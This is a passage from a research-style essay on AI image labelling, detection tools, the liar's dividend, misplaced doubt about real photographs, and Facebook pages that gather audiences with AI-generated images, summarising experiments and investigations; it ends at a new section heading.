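Labelling some posts can change how people judge the rest. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU whether the claims in news posts were true. The posts combined true and false claims with AI images and human-made ones. One group saw no labels. A second group saw the words "AI-Generated" in a corner of every AI image. A third group also saw labels, but some AI images lacked one and some human-made images wrongly had one.

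The researchers considered three ways labels might work. Labels might make people think harder about every post, as accuracy prompts are supposed to, or only about the labelled ones. Or people might treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false" and no label as meaning "true". The results fit the third explanation best.

The table gives the share of people who believed each kind of claim. These are estimates for a typical participant and post, calculated from the published regression, and could be off by one or two percentage points.

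| | No labels | Correct labels | Some labels missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Correct labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they reduced belief in true claims with AI images by about twice as many points. They also made false claims with human-made images slightly more convincing. All three effects were significant when the researchers combined the two labelled groups and compared them with the unlabelled group. In their summary, the researchers report a smaller benefit because they compare labelled images with unlabelled ones. Participants correctly rejected false claims 84.9% of the time when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

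Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ = 0.41 vs. 0.47, p = 0.046). When some labels were missing or wrong, people believed false claims with AI images about as often as people who saw no labels.

One explanation is the implied truth effect: people assume that a platform has checked everything, so anything unlabelled must be fine. Another is that the labels drew attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as putting a new caption on an old photograph. Altay and Gilardi's experiment on headlines found no such side effect on unlabelled items, so the effect may be specific to pictures.

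The experiment probably exaggerates some of the harm. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true, which may have produced odd pairings of image and caption. Half of the claims with human-made images were also false. Most real photographs in a feed don't accompany false claims, so a little extra trust in them would do less damage there than in the experiment.

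Participants relied on the labels even though they doubted them. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none. The question may have prompted that answer. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest also marking authentic content, so that viewers don't have to infer anything from a missing label. YouTube already adds a "Captured with a camera" note to the descriptions of some videos.

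### Labels on harmless pictures

The label experiments described so far used news-like posts, most of them false. The closest test on harmless content is Chen and colleagues' 105-person experiment, which used both low-stakes and high-stakes images and varied how much detail their labels gave. The shortest label was just "AI-generated". A longer one added a description of the picture and the name of the AI model, and the longest also warned that the image might not represent real events.

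People found the longest label clearer and more informative than the others. But for images of both mountains and protests, the amount of detail had no significant effect on how believable people found an image or how much they wanted to like, share or comment on it. A platform could probably explain more on harmless pictures without losing many likes, but the extra detail probably wouldn't make people more careful either. The experiment included no unlabelled AI images, so it didn't measure how labelling itself affects responses to harmless pictures. It was also too small to rule out modest effects.

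Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts in their TikTok sample. Creators had added many of the labels, so the labelled and unlabelled posts may have differed in other ways. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which posts with AI labels received less engagement. Creators who expect a label to reduce their views have a reason not to add one.

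People may think better of a more detailed disclosure without trusting the picture. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a system that lets creators list the AI tools they used, explain why they used them and mark the altered parts of an image. Fifteen viewers looked at posts about a war. They used the information, but those who thought well of it did not consistently trust what the picture showed. People have more reason to be careful with a war picture than with a picture of a kitten, and 15 viewers are too few to measure an effect.

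An indifferent viewer may send the kitten video to her mother despite the label. If the label stays on the video when it is shared, her mother will also know that it is AI-generated. Both would then be better informed, even if engagement stayed the same and the label did little to weaken any message in the video.

### How many fakes carry a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether platforms add these labels. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, a fairly low-stakes subject. They uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from empty accounts without disclosing that AI had made them, and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

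| Platform | Uploads labelled | Does the platform require creators to label realistic AI content? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Video and audio, but not images |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | Yes |
| X | 7 of 17 | No |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (videos only) | Yes |

The platforms did worse in a test earlier in 2026 by the publication Indicator, in which YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%, though the two tests used different files. Even a correct label can be hard to see, because Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

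Platforms mostly find AI content by looking for provenance data, which AI tools attach to a file to record where it came from. Some tools store a signed record alongside the picture, following the C2PA industry standard. Others hide a watermark in the pixels, as Google's SynthID does. Fifteen of the 17 files carried such data, but platforms labelled only 34 of the 52 uploads of those files, so missing provenance data explains few of the missing labels. For example, TikTok and YouTube didn't label a video from OpenAI.

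Platforms also remove much of this provenance data. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, although OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still recognise the companies' hidden marks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the file. If someone saves a labelled kitten image from one app and posts it on another, the second app may therefore have nothing to detect. Taking a screenshot also discards any signed provenance record.

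Label coverage was worse for real posts on serious subjects. At the end of August 2026, the researchers collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", as well as terms about AI. Three of them checked a random sample of 500 for deepfakes, which EU law defines broadly as realistic fakes of things that exist or could exist. The platform had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes they found on risky subjects. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fakery, so the 33% figure may not apply to fakes good enough to fool them.

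If a label lowers belief in a fake by about a quarter of a standard deviation but only a third of fakes have one, the average fall across all fakes is about 0.08 standard deviations. Any extra trust in the unlabelled fakes would make the average fall smaller.

### What EU law now requires

The EU's AI Act gives companies and professional users a legal duty to disclose some AI content. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It divides the work between two groups:

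- **Providers**, who develop AI tools, must put machine-readable marks in the images, video, audio and text that the tools generate.
- **Deployers**, who use the tools professionally, must clearly tell viewers when they publish a deepfake, at the latest when a viewer first sees it. The hidden mark from the provider isn't enough.

Providers of tools that were already on the market before August had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the marking duty (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Both duties now apply in full. Nobody has to label content made before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

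The law covers more low-stakes content than the word "deepfake" suggests. The Commission counts an image or video as resembling something real if what it shows could plausibly exist, which probably includes a lifelike video of rabbits on a trampoline but not a cat with human fingers. Obviously artistic or fictional works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them.

The largest gap is that Article 50 doesn't apply to people who make and share deepfakes for personal reasons. Someone who regularly earns money from such videos counts as a professional and must disclose that they are AI-generated, but someone who posts an AI-generated kitten for fun doesn't have to, and neither do friends who share it.

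Platforms that only host the video fall under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health. The Act suggests prominent labels on realistic fakes as one measure but, as Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, doesn't oblige platforms to use them. If someone shares an AI-generated kitten video for fun, viewers will usually see a label only if the platform finds the provider's mark and chooses to label the video.

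## The cost of doubting real photographs

Tips and labels meant to make viewers doubt AI images may also make them doubt real ones. If most pictures in a feed are real, a small rise in the share of them that viewers doubt can add more mistakes than a large improvement in catching fakes removes.

### A feed of 1,000 pictures

In the first experiment in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, people who read tips illustrated with AI images caught 74.3% of fakes, compared with 61.3% for people who read no tips. They also called 20% of real photographs fake, compared with 16% without tips. The table applies these percentages to a feed of 1,000 images with 50 fakes and to one where half the images are fake.

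| | Without tips | With illustrated tips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 fakes, 950 real photos** | | | |
| Fakes caught | 31 | 37 | about +6.5 |
| Real photos doubted | 152 | 190 | +38 |
| **500 fakes, 500 real photos** | | | |
| Fakes caught | 307 | 372 | +65 |
| Real photos doubted | 80 | 100 | +20 |

In the first feed, people given tips catch six or seven more fakes but doubt about 38 more real photographs, so they misjudge about 31 more pictures overall. With or without tips, only about one in six of the pictures they call fake is actually fake.

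The same tips are clearly useful in the second feed. If missing a fake is as bad as doubting a real photograph, the tips do as much good as harm when about 23% of images are fake, which is close to the share of AI imagery that Stanusch and colleagues found in their TikTok search results. If only 5% are fake, the tips are worthwhile only if missing a fake is at least about six times as bad as doubting a real photograph.

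The 5% figure is an assumption, and so is the idea that people would judge images in a feed as they did in the test. Two thirds of the test images were fake, and people would probably call images fake less often after scrolling past hundreds of ordinary photographs.

The rise in doubt is also uncertain, because the experiment's 98% confidence interval, applied to the first feed, runs from 12 fewer real photographs doubted to 88 more. The next table applies the results of both studies by Geissler and colleagues to the feed with 50 fakes.

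| Lesson | Extra fakes caught, first study | Extra real photos doubted, first study | Extra fakes caught, second study | Extra real photos doubted, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written tips | 4 | 9 | 6 | 53 |
| Illustrated tips | 6 | 38 | 6 | 2 |
| Game | 2 | 25 | 5 | 81 |

The gain in fakes caught is fairly steady, but the number of real photographs people doubt varies widely, mostly because the samples are small. Only the game in the second study produced a statistically significant increase in doubt. The illustrated tips may add almost no doubt about real photographs, as the second study suggests, or they may do more harm than good in a feed where most images are real.

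The examples used in a lesson may affect how much doubt it causes. Geissler and colleagues describe a study of AI-generated faces in which training made people more likely to call any face synthetic, probably because it showed them no real faces. Their own illustrated tips also used only AI images. The half-hour session for intelligence analysts included seven real photographs, and the analysts recognised more real photographs afterwards. Showing people ordinary blur and odd lighting in real photographs might make them less likely to doubt some genuine ones.

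### Real photographs that look fake

There are already real photographs that a large majority of people judge to be fake. Microsoft's online quiz contained more than 1,000 images, about a third of them real. Only three images had a success rate below 20%, and Roca and colleagues report that all three were real photographs. According to TechSpot, 12%, 14% and 18% of players recognised them as real.

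All three photographs came from the United States National Archives and showed the military in unusual settings. In the most doubted one, of American troops in Afghanistan, a fast shutter had frozen the helicopter's rotor blades, and the light and colours looked unnatural. The most convincing fakes made by the usual kind of image generator fooled fewer people than these photographs did, with 21% and 23% of players spotting them. These were only three of about 350 photographs, and the researchers didn't choose them to be typical, so they show how badly people can misjudge a real picture rather than how often.

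People make the same mistake with unusual subjects outside war photography. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, De Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues showed 255 people pairs of pictures of cars or buildings, one real and one AI-generated, and asked which was the AI image. When the real picture looked futuristic and the AI one looked ordinary, people were right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants seem to have treated a futuristic design as a sign of AI.

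It is also harder to confirm that a photograph is real than to show that an image is fake, because a visible error such as a sixth finger is strong evidence of a fake, while the lack of one proves very little. This would explain why, in the 2024 website test by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy reached 99% on the most obvious AI image but was no higher than 92% on any real photograph.

People who learn from AI-generated sunsets and kittens to distrust dramatic light and strange scenes could apply the same rule to news photographs. They might then doubt real ones, which often show strange scenes because ordinary scenes rarely make the news.

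Misplaced doubt can also hurt the person who published the photograph. In the August 2026 Nielsen Norman Group study described by Pipeline Mag, 77 American adults rated versions of a made-up consulting firm's homepage. Those who suspected a picture was AI-generated rated the whole site lower, even when it was a real photograph.

That result is weak because the study reports neither the number of people who suspected AI nor a significance test. People who disliked a page for other reasons may also have been quicker to suspect its picture. If the effect is real, though, a firm that paid a photographer can lose trust in the same way as one that used an AI image generator.

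Telling viewers that a person made a picture may not restore their trust in it. Pipeline Mag also describes an experiment by Yang, Liu and colleagues in which 276 people saw a product page for a power bank or a perfume. An "AI-generated" watermark lowered the perceived authenticity of the power bank page by about half a point, but a "human-generated" watermark had no significant effect. For the two products combined, the AI watermark's effect wasn't significant either. The experiment didn't test viewers who already suspected a fake, who might have found the human label more useful.

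### Detection tools also doubt real photographs

People who are unsure about a picture can upload it to a detection tool, which estimates the chance that AI made it. NewsGuard, an organisation that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five of these tools on 15 real photographs of the war between the United States and Iran. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that the tools called real photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 checks, or 13%. The team also used AI to make two edited copies of each photograph. One had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other changed the photograph's meaning, for example by making a ship appear to be sinking.

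| Tool | Real photos called AI (of 15) | Retouched photos called AI | Photos with changed meaning called AI (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 93% | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 80% | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 87% | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 27% | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 27% | 5 |

NewsGuard reports Hive's result on the last test as both nine images and 73%, which would be 11 images. With either figure, the two tools that never flagged a real photograph missed the largest number of serious alterations. AI or Not did well on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but 15 photographs are too few to rank the tools. The tools disagreed about 35 of the 45 images, so a user who tried several for reassurance would usually have received conflicting answers.

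The makers' explanations suggest that detection tools are especially likely to misjudge pictures in a feed. ScamAI's co-founder said that the tools generally need high-resolution images. ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed errors on resizing and compression, and on the blur, high contrast and unusual lighting common in photographs from war zones.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms in a mostly real feed. Microsoft's detector, still in development at the time, correctly classified more than 95% of both real and AI images. At exactly 95%, it would flag about 48 of the 50 fakes in the 1,000-image feed and about 48 of the 950 real photographs, so half of the pictures it flagged would be real. A tool that wrongly flagged 13% of real photographs would flag more than 120 of them.

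DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can't Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* describes a Guardian report that AI tools dismissed pictures of graves in Minab, Iran, as fake. Experts and investigators on the ground later confirmed that the pictures were real.

General-purpose chatbots often make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise AI-generated content. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found that three leading chatbots failed to identify Sora videos without watermarks between 78% and 95% of the time. In a New York Times test, ChatGPT couldn't recognise an image it had made moments earlier, according to The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). Chatbots also struggle to trace real photographs. Columbia Journalism Review asked seven models where, when and by whom real photographs were taken, and only 14 of 280 answers were right on all three points, so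 a chatbot's failure to trace a photograph is not a good reason to trust or doubt the photograph.

### The liar's dividend

People can exploit doubt about real images. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. If the audience knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera may only need to suggest that the recording is fake, without proving it.

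Detection tools can make such a claim seem authoritative. During the Iran war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or injured him. Blachez and colleagues report that opponents posted a result from the detection tool Hive giving a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and claimed this proved he was dead. Comparison with other footage of the café confirmed that the video was real. A filter or light edit that blurred the background had apparently misled the tool.

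Experiments suggest that falsely dismissing a true story as misinformation works better against written reports than against video. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real politicians' scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician, and did so more than staying silent or apologising. The tactic was largely ineffective against video evidence, and it didn't lower participants' general trust in the media.

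The reassuring finding about video may not last. The politicians' denials probably failed because people assumed that video was hard to fake, and AI video has improved a great deal since then. In Xue and colleagues' November 2025 test, people accepted about four in ten AI videos even when trying to spot them. If viewers learn how easily they can mistake AI videos for real ones, denying a video may become as effective as denying a newspaper article.

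General warnings about deepfakes could speed up that change. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested such warnings on political videos in two online experiments. The warnings didn't make people better at spotting manipulated videos, but they did make people believe that the videos they had watched were fake, including the real ones. In signal detection terms, the warnings changed people's lean but not their sensitivity. A warning that fakes exist gives viewers a reason to doubt every video without helping them tell which ones are fake. Labels at least single out particular pictures, although they can make unlabelled ones seem more trustworthy.

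### When general doubt is reasonable

Some loss of trust in photographs may be justified. iAfrica reports that fact-checkers and media experts called the volume of AI-generated misinformation about the Iran war unprecedented. One of them, Timothy Graham, told the BBC that work that once needed professional video production now takes minutes. If Das's figure of 54% for recent image generators means that people are close to guessing, someone who still trusts every lifelike picture is making a mistake that a general warning could correct.

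The right amount of doubt depends on how common fakes are. If a viewer can't tell fake from real by looking, her confidence that a picture is real should match the share of real pictures in that setting. In a feed of 1,000 pictures, that means 95% confidence if 50 are fake and 50% if 500 are. In the feed with 50 fakes, a warning that lowered her confidence from 100% to 95% would make it more accurate, but one that lowered it to 75% would make it less accurate than before.

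This argument supports doubting some sources more than others. An anonymous account that posts dramatic war footage deserves much less trust than a news agency or a friend's holiday album. The advice to "be sceptical of images online" doesn't make this distinction. Viewers who adjusted their doubt to the source could be warier of likely fakes without rejecting real photographs just because the light looked odd.

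The harm done by doubting a real photograph also depends on what it shows. Doubting a real picture of a kitten usually does a viewer about as little harm as believing a fake one, so 38 doubted photographs of pets would do little harm. Doubting real photographs of a flooded town might discourage donations, and doubting real photographs of mass graves might help the people responsible for them.

Constantly checking images takes effort even when it leads to the right answer. Cuihua Shen, who studies online misinformation at UC Davis, argues that trusting what we see used to save mental effort, and that making scepticism the default shifts the burden of bad content from platforms to individuals. She compares online information to a reservoir that a few polluters can spoil for everyone. Shen's work includes teaching media literacy, but she considers it insufficient because it doesn't address the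 underlying structural problems. Platforms could reduce the spread of bad content, she says, but they may profit from the engagement it attracts. Her argument is about who should bear the burden, and it doesn't measure how large that burden is.

Dynamic Business' *Why that 'perfect' product photo might be costing shoppers trust* reports that Australians surveyed by the company Auros.ai said they stop about four times a week, on average, to ask whether an advert is real or AI-generated. If each pause takes half a minute, that adds up to less than two hours a year. The survey relied on people's memories and covered only adverts, but it suggests that lost time is a smaller problem than lost trust, as 59% of the Australians surveyed didn't trust products advertised with AI to match their descriptions.

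Governments could shift some of the burden back to platforms and the people who post false content, but this could also suppress true information. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods penalises people and platforms that share content deemed false or misleading. Critics say government ministers can use it to silence them.

### What an evaluation should measure

An evaluation of tips, warnings or detection tools needs to report accuracy on real images as well as on fakes. Researchers can then use sensitivity and lean, the two measures of signal detection theory, to tell whether people got better at telling real images from fakes or only became more suspicious. Overall accuracy alone can hide the difference, because it depends on how many fakes are in the test. The illustrated tips would raise overall accuracy by 4.5 points in a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, but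 lower it by about 3 points in the feed with 50 fakes.

Researchers should therefore recalculate their results for several plausible shares of fakes and report the share at which the intervention starts to do more good than harm. They also need a strict enough limit on acceptable harm. Geissler and colleagues set theirs at five percentage points. In the feed with 50 fakes, a drop of that size means that people doubt 48 more real photographs, about seven times the number of extra fakes that illustrated tips help them catch. For the tips to break even there, the drop would have to be below 0.7 points.

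Measuring such a small drop takes a large study. If each person saw five real photographs, as in Geissler and colleagues' experiment, a study would need roughly 11,000 people in each group to estimate the drop to within 0.7 points. Showing each person more real photographs would reduce that number and make the test more like a social media feed.

Geissler and colleagues counted "probably fake" and "definitely fake" as the same answer, so their figures don't separate slight doubt about a real photograph from outright rejection. If people instead rated how likely a picture is to be real, from 0 to 100, researchers could check whether their confidence matches the actual share of real pictures. Researchers should also measure willingness to share separately for true and false items, and measure it again some weeks later, because people could forget the skills a lesson taught them but remain generally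 suspicious.

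## Whether accepting harmless fakes makes people easier to persuade

Some people worry that AI-generated kittens and cottages prepare viewers for something worse. The worry rests on an argument with four steps:

- Many people accept harmless fakes.
- Accepting them becomes a habit, or it gathers people into an audience for whoever posts the fakes.
- Someone can use that habit or audience to sell people a product, a candidate or a policy.
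- Harmless fakes therefore matter politically.

The nearly 2,000 birthday wishes that Miskolczi counted under AI images of strangers suggest that the first step holds for many viewers at least some of the time. The second step combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that viewers form a habit, which would make them less careful with everything they see, whoever posted it. The other is that a page gains an audience, which its owner can reach again even if nobody in it has become less careful.

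### Whether the habit carries over

No published experiment seems to have tested whether accepting harmless fakes makes people careless about serious ones. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. For a few weeks, half of the participants would see a feed full of unlabelled AI-generated pets and homes, while the other half would see real ones. Both groups would then judge the same false political images.

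The indirect evidence is mixed. People find an image more credible when they have seen it before, but seeing many AI-generated kittens doesn't make a picture of a politician's arrest familiar. Looking at many fakes can also make people more suspicious. Members of the forum r/RealOrAI became more likely over the year to mistake real posts for AI. But they are enthusiasts who often find out whether a post was AI-generated, while most people who scroll past a fake never do.

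People also seem to be more careful with some subjects than others. Chen and colleagues' participants were slightly more interested in looking up images of protests than images of mountains. If that is typical, someone can be careless about pictures of kittens and still check a picture of a riot. The habit claim is plausible but still a guess.

### Pages that grow on AI images

The audience claim has much better support. In an early study, *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images, most of them harmless-looking. Houses or cabins appeared on 43 pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. The median page had 81,000 followers. An AI-generated image of a kitchen, posted by a page that had previously been about cooking, drew 40 million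 views in one quarter of 2023.

Many of those viewers had never chosen to follow such pages. Recommended posts from unconnected accounts rose from 8% of Facebook feed views in 2021 to 24% in 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the algorithm promoted the images because people reacted to them.

Some owners put a link in the first comment, which led to a website full of adverts. Others pretended to sell the animals, homes or objects in the pictures. Accounts that appeared to be fake replied to people who had admired a picture, offering products that didn't exist or asking for personal details. Accepting these pictures helps scammers find targets, because they can see who has congratulated an AI-generated child on her painting.

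Fifty of the pages had changed their names, and many of these had previously covered an unrelated subject. The page "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. In the last days of 2023 it took its new name and began posting AI images, and it gained more than 300,000 followers within about a week. That is too fast to be natural, so some of the followers were probably fake accounts. The follower counts of such pages therefore overstate how many people their owners can reach.

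DiResta and Goldstein found the pages by searching for repeated captions, following links between pages and watching their own feeds, so the 125 pages aren't a representative sample of Facebook. They couldn't establish what the owners ultimately wanted. A few pages ran political adverts, but these were not demonstrably manipulative. Goldstein told Connecticut Public (2024) that some owners might have planned to switch to selling goods or to politics, but that most had probably just discovered a good way to get attention.

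### From cottages to candidates

Later investigations found many pages that mix harmless and political content. 404 Media described one called Faithful, which posted AI-generated images of sculptures made from recycled bottles, Bible quotations and posts about Donald Trump. It also linked to a site full of adverts that carried a story about an AI-generated stepfather who stood up to bullies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) found AI images of invented military veterans endorsing candidates in the US election. The election posts it collected from pages with administrators outside the US drew 1.5 million interactions.

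The closest match to the worry that harmless fakes make people easier to persuade is in *Revealed*, by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact. It describes 11 Facebook pages that posted heart-warming fakes about British politicians, mostly with AI images. One post shows Nigel Farage, leader of the party Reform UK, crouching beside a dog in a blue cape. According to the caption, he and his partner had bought a failing shelter and rescued 47 dogs. The post drew 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions, and one admirer commented that many people would vote for someone who shows compassion to animals.

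A picture of a man and a dog is about as low-stakes as a picture of a kitten to someone who only wants a nice story, but it also works as campaign material. A page that posts it doesn't have to lure people with harmless content first and switch to politics later.

Full Fact found no link between the pages and the politicians. At least one account apparently in Vietnam managed 10 of the 11 pages, and many of the pages sent readers to websites with adverts. The stories seem to be interchangeable. Farage supposedly saved abandoned baby twins, and Silverman (2025), in *Celebrity slop*, describes a similar hoax in which the American talk-show host Stephen Colbert adopted "abandoned" twins. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced 340 pages, largely run from Vietnam, that reused one template to praise politicians from opposing parties, so the people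 running them are unlikely to care who wins.

Other networks post hostile content from the start. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes pages that pose as small American newsrooms and portray Muslims and immigrants as threats. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2026) describes a Sri Lankan network that aimed anti-migrant posts at the UK. Bråthen's *Utenlandske Facebook-sider sprer innhold om norsk politikk* (2026) reports that 233 foreign-run pages posted about politics for Norwegians, and that their posts drew nearly 80% of the reactions in one Norwegian Facebook group.

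| Investigation | Pages | What drew people in | Apparent source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiResta and Goldstein | 125 | Cabins, children, carvings, Jesus | Adverts on outside websites, fake products |
| Full Fact | 11 | Touching stories about politicians | Adverts on outside websites |
| Lavigne and colleagues | 340 | Invented stories about politics, celebrities and sport | Adverts on outside websites |
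| Center for the Study of Organized Hate | 500 | Hostile posts, death hoaxes, celebrity gossip | Adverts on outside websites |

Operators usually want advertising money, and any persuasion is a by-product. The best evidence that they build an audience first and exploit it later comes from a joint investigation by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and CNN. Scam networks attracted followers on X and then steered them towards fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes, but they attracted them with anti-Muslim content rather than harmless content such as kitten pictures.

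Someone can build a political audience without starting with harmless fakes. Of the 500 Cambodia-linked pages, 242 dated from 2026, and the whole network already had 2.8 million followers. When a platform recommends posts to strangers, a new page can reach people without years of audience building. Harmless AI images are one easy way to gather an audience, but no investigation has followed the same people from seeing those images to seeing political posts and measured whether their opinions changed.

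### Whether pictures persuade better than words

A page that has an audience still has to persuade some of its viewers. Video seems to do more to convince people that an event happened than to change their opinions because of it.

Groh and Sankaranarayanan (2024) cite an experiment with three false news videos in which people found stories more credible as video than in another form. In 2021 Chloe Wittenberg, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested how video affects belief and attitudes, using 72 persuasive political clips and 7,609 Americans. For each clip, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither. They were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they watched the video than if they read the transcript, but video's advantage was much smaller for attitudes. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2021) found that political deepfakes persuaded people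 about as much as false claims in text did.

The evidence on still images is just as mixed. Guo and colleagues found that people believed headlines more when they thought the fake images beside them looked realistic. But adding a picture to simulated social media posts had no significant effect.

Fakes can also do damage when viewers doubt them. PsyPost describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations, although viewers rated the videos far less believable than genuine material. Perhaps an unflattering scene leaves an impression even on people who don't believe it. If so, the flattering fakes of Farage would be more effective than their crude errors suggest, though nobody has measured whether they won him any support.

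### Warned and still swayed

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a known fake can influence people. Clark and Lewandowsky made their own videos for the three experiments, so no participant could have seen them before.

In the first experiment, 175 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official, and watched a minute of apparently secret footage from a bar. One group was warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, then saw a deepfake in which Carter admits taking a bribe. The control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group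 −0.40, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. The 52 people who accepted that the video was a deepfake also averaged 0.87.

The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added a real video with the same script and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The control group averaged −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
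| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as persuasive as the real confession. The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence, measured against the control group. The general warning reduced it almost as much, but also weakened the influence of the real confession. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so these percentages are rough.

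The third experiment used a subject much closer to everyday gossip. In the video, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confesses that someone saw her eating meat. Among the 223 British participants, those who saw the deepfake after a specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04 when asked whether she had been seen eating a burger. Those who saw the real video without a warning averaged 2.00. This experiment had no control group, so it is unclear how much the video contributed to the 1.04 rating.

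The lasting influence has other possible explanations. "Deepfake" describes how a video was made, so viewers could believe the warning and still assume that the video re-created a real confession. Because Carter is fictional, participants may also have taken the confession as a storyteller's way of showing that he was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out confusion about the fictional setting, although participants' written explanations showed no sign of it.

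A larger study addressed the first of these problems. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, had 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician of being the driver. Some of them first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The warning lowered guilt scores considerably, but the scores stayed significantly higher than those of people who had seen no video.

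The scoring probably exaggerates the remaining influence, however. Each score averaged three guilt ratings with three written answers. Coders marked an answer −3 if it didn't mention the politician, 0 if it expressed doubt about his involvement and 3 if it blamed him. A warned viewer who wrote in all three answers that an unconfirmed claim blamed the politician would therefore score 1.5 points higher than a control participant who had never heard the accusation and didn't mention him, even if both gave the same guilt ratings. Some remaining influence is also reasonable, since a claim that is "likely" false could still be true.

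Warnings on fake videos therefore seem to help a good deal without undoing all the damage, so labels may not make harmless-looking political fakes safe. A viewer who reads "AI-generated" under the picture of Farage and the dog may still keep some of the impression that he is kind to animals.

### Labels on written arguments

Labels have even less effect when the content makes an argument rather than shows a scene. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on AI-written policy messages with 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the third who wrote it.

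The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label had no detectable effect on this shift, although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have reduced the persuasive effect by more than about a fifth. The label also did not significantly change how accurate the message seemed or how willing people were to share it.

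The 9.74-point shift is the difference between people's views before and after reading, and the study had no comparison group that read nothing about the policy. Some of the shift may come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers chose policies on which few people have strong views, and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. The labels called the AI an "expert", so a plainer or more sceptical label might have reduced the messages' effect more.

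Still, it makes sense that labels would affect images and written arguments differently. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels lowered belief in claims that rested mainly on a misleading AI image. An argument for paying student athletes rests on reasons and facts, which are equally good or bad whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Persuasion by conversation

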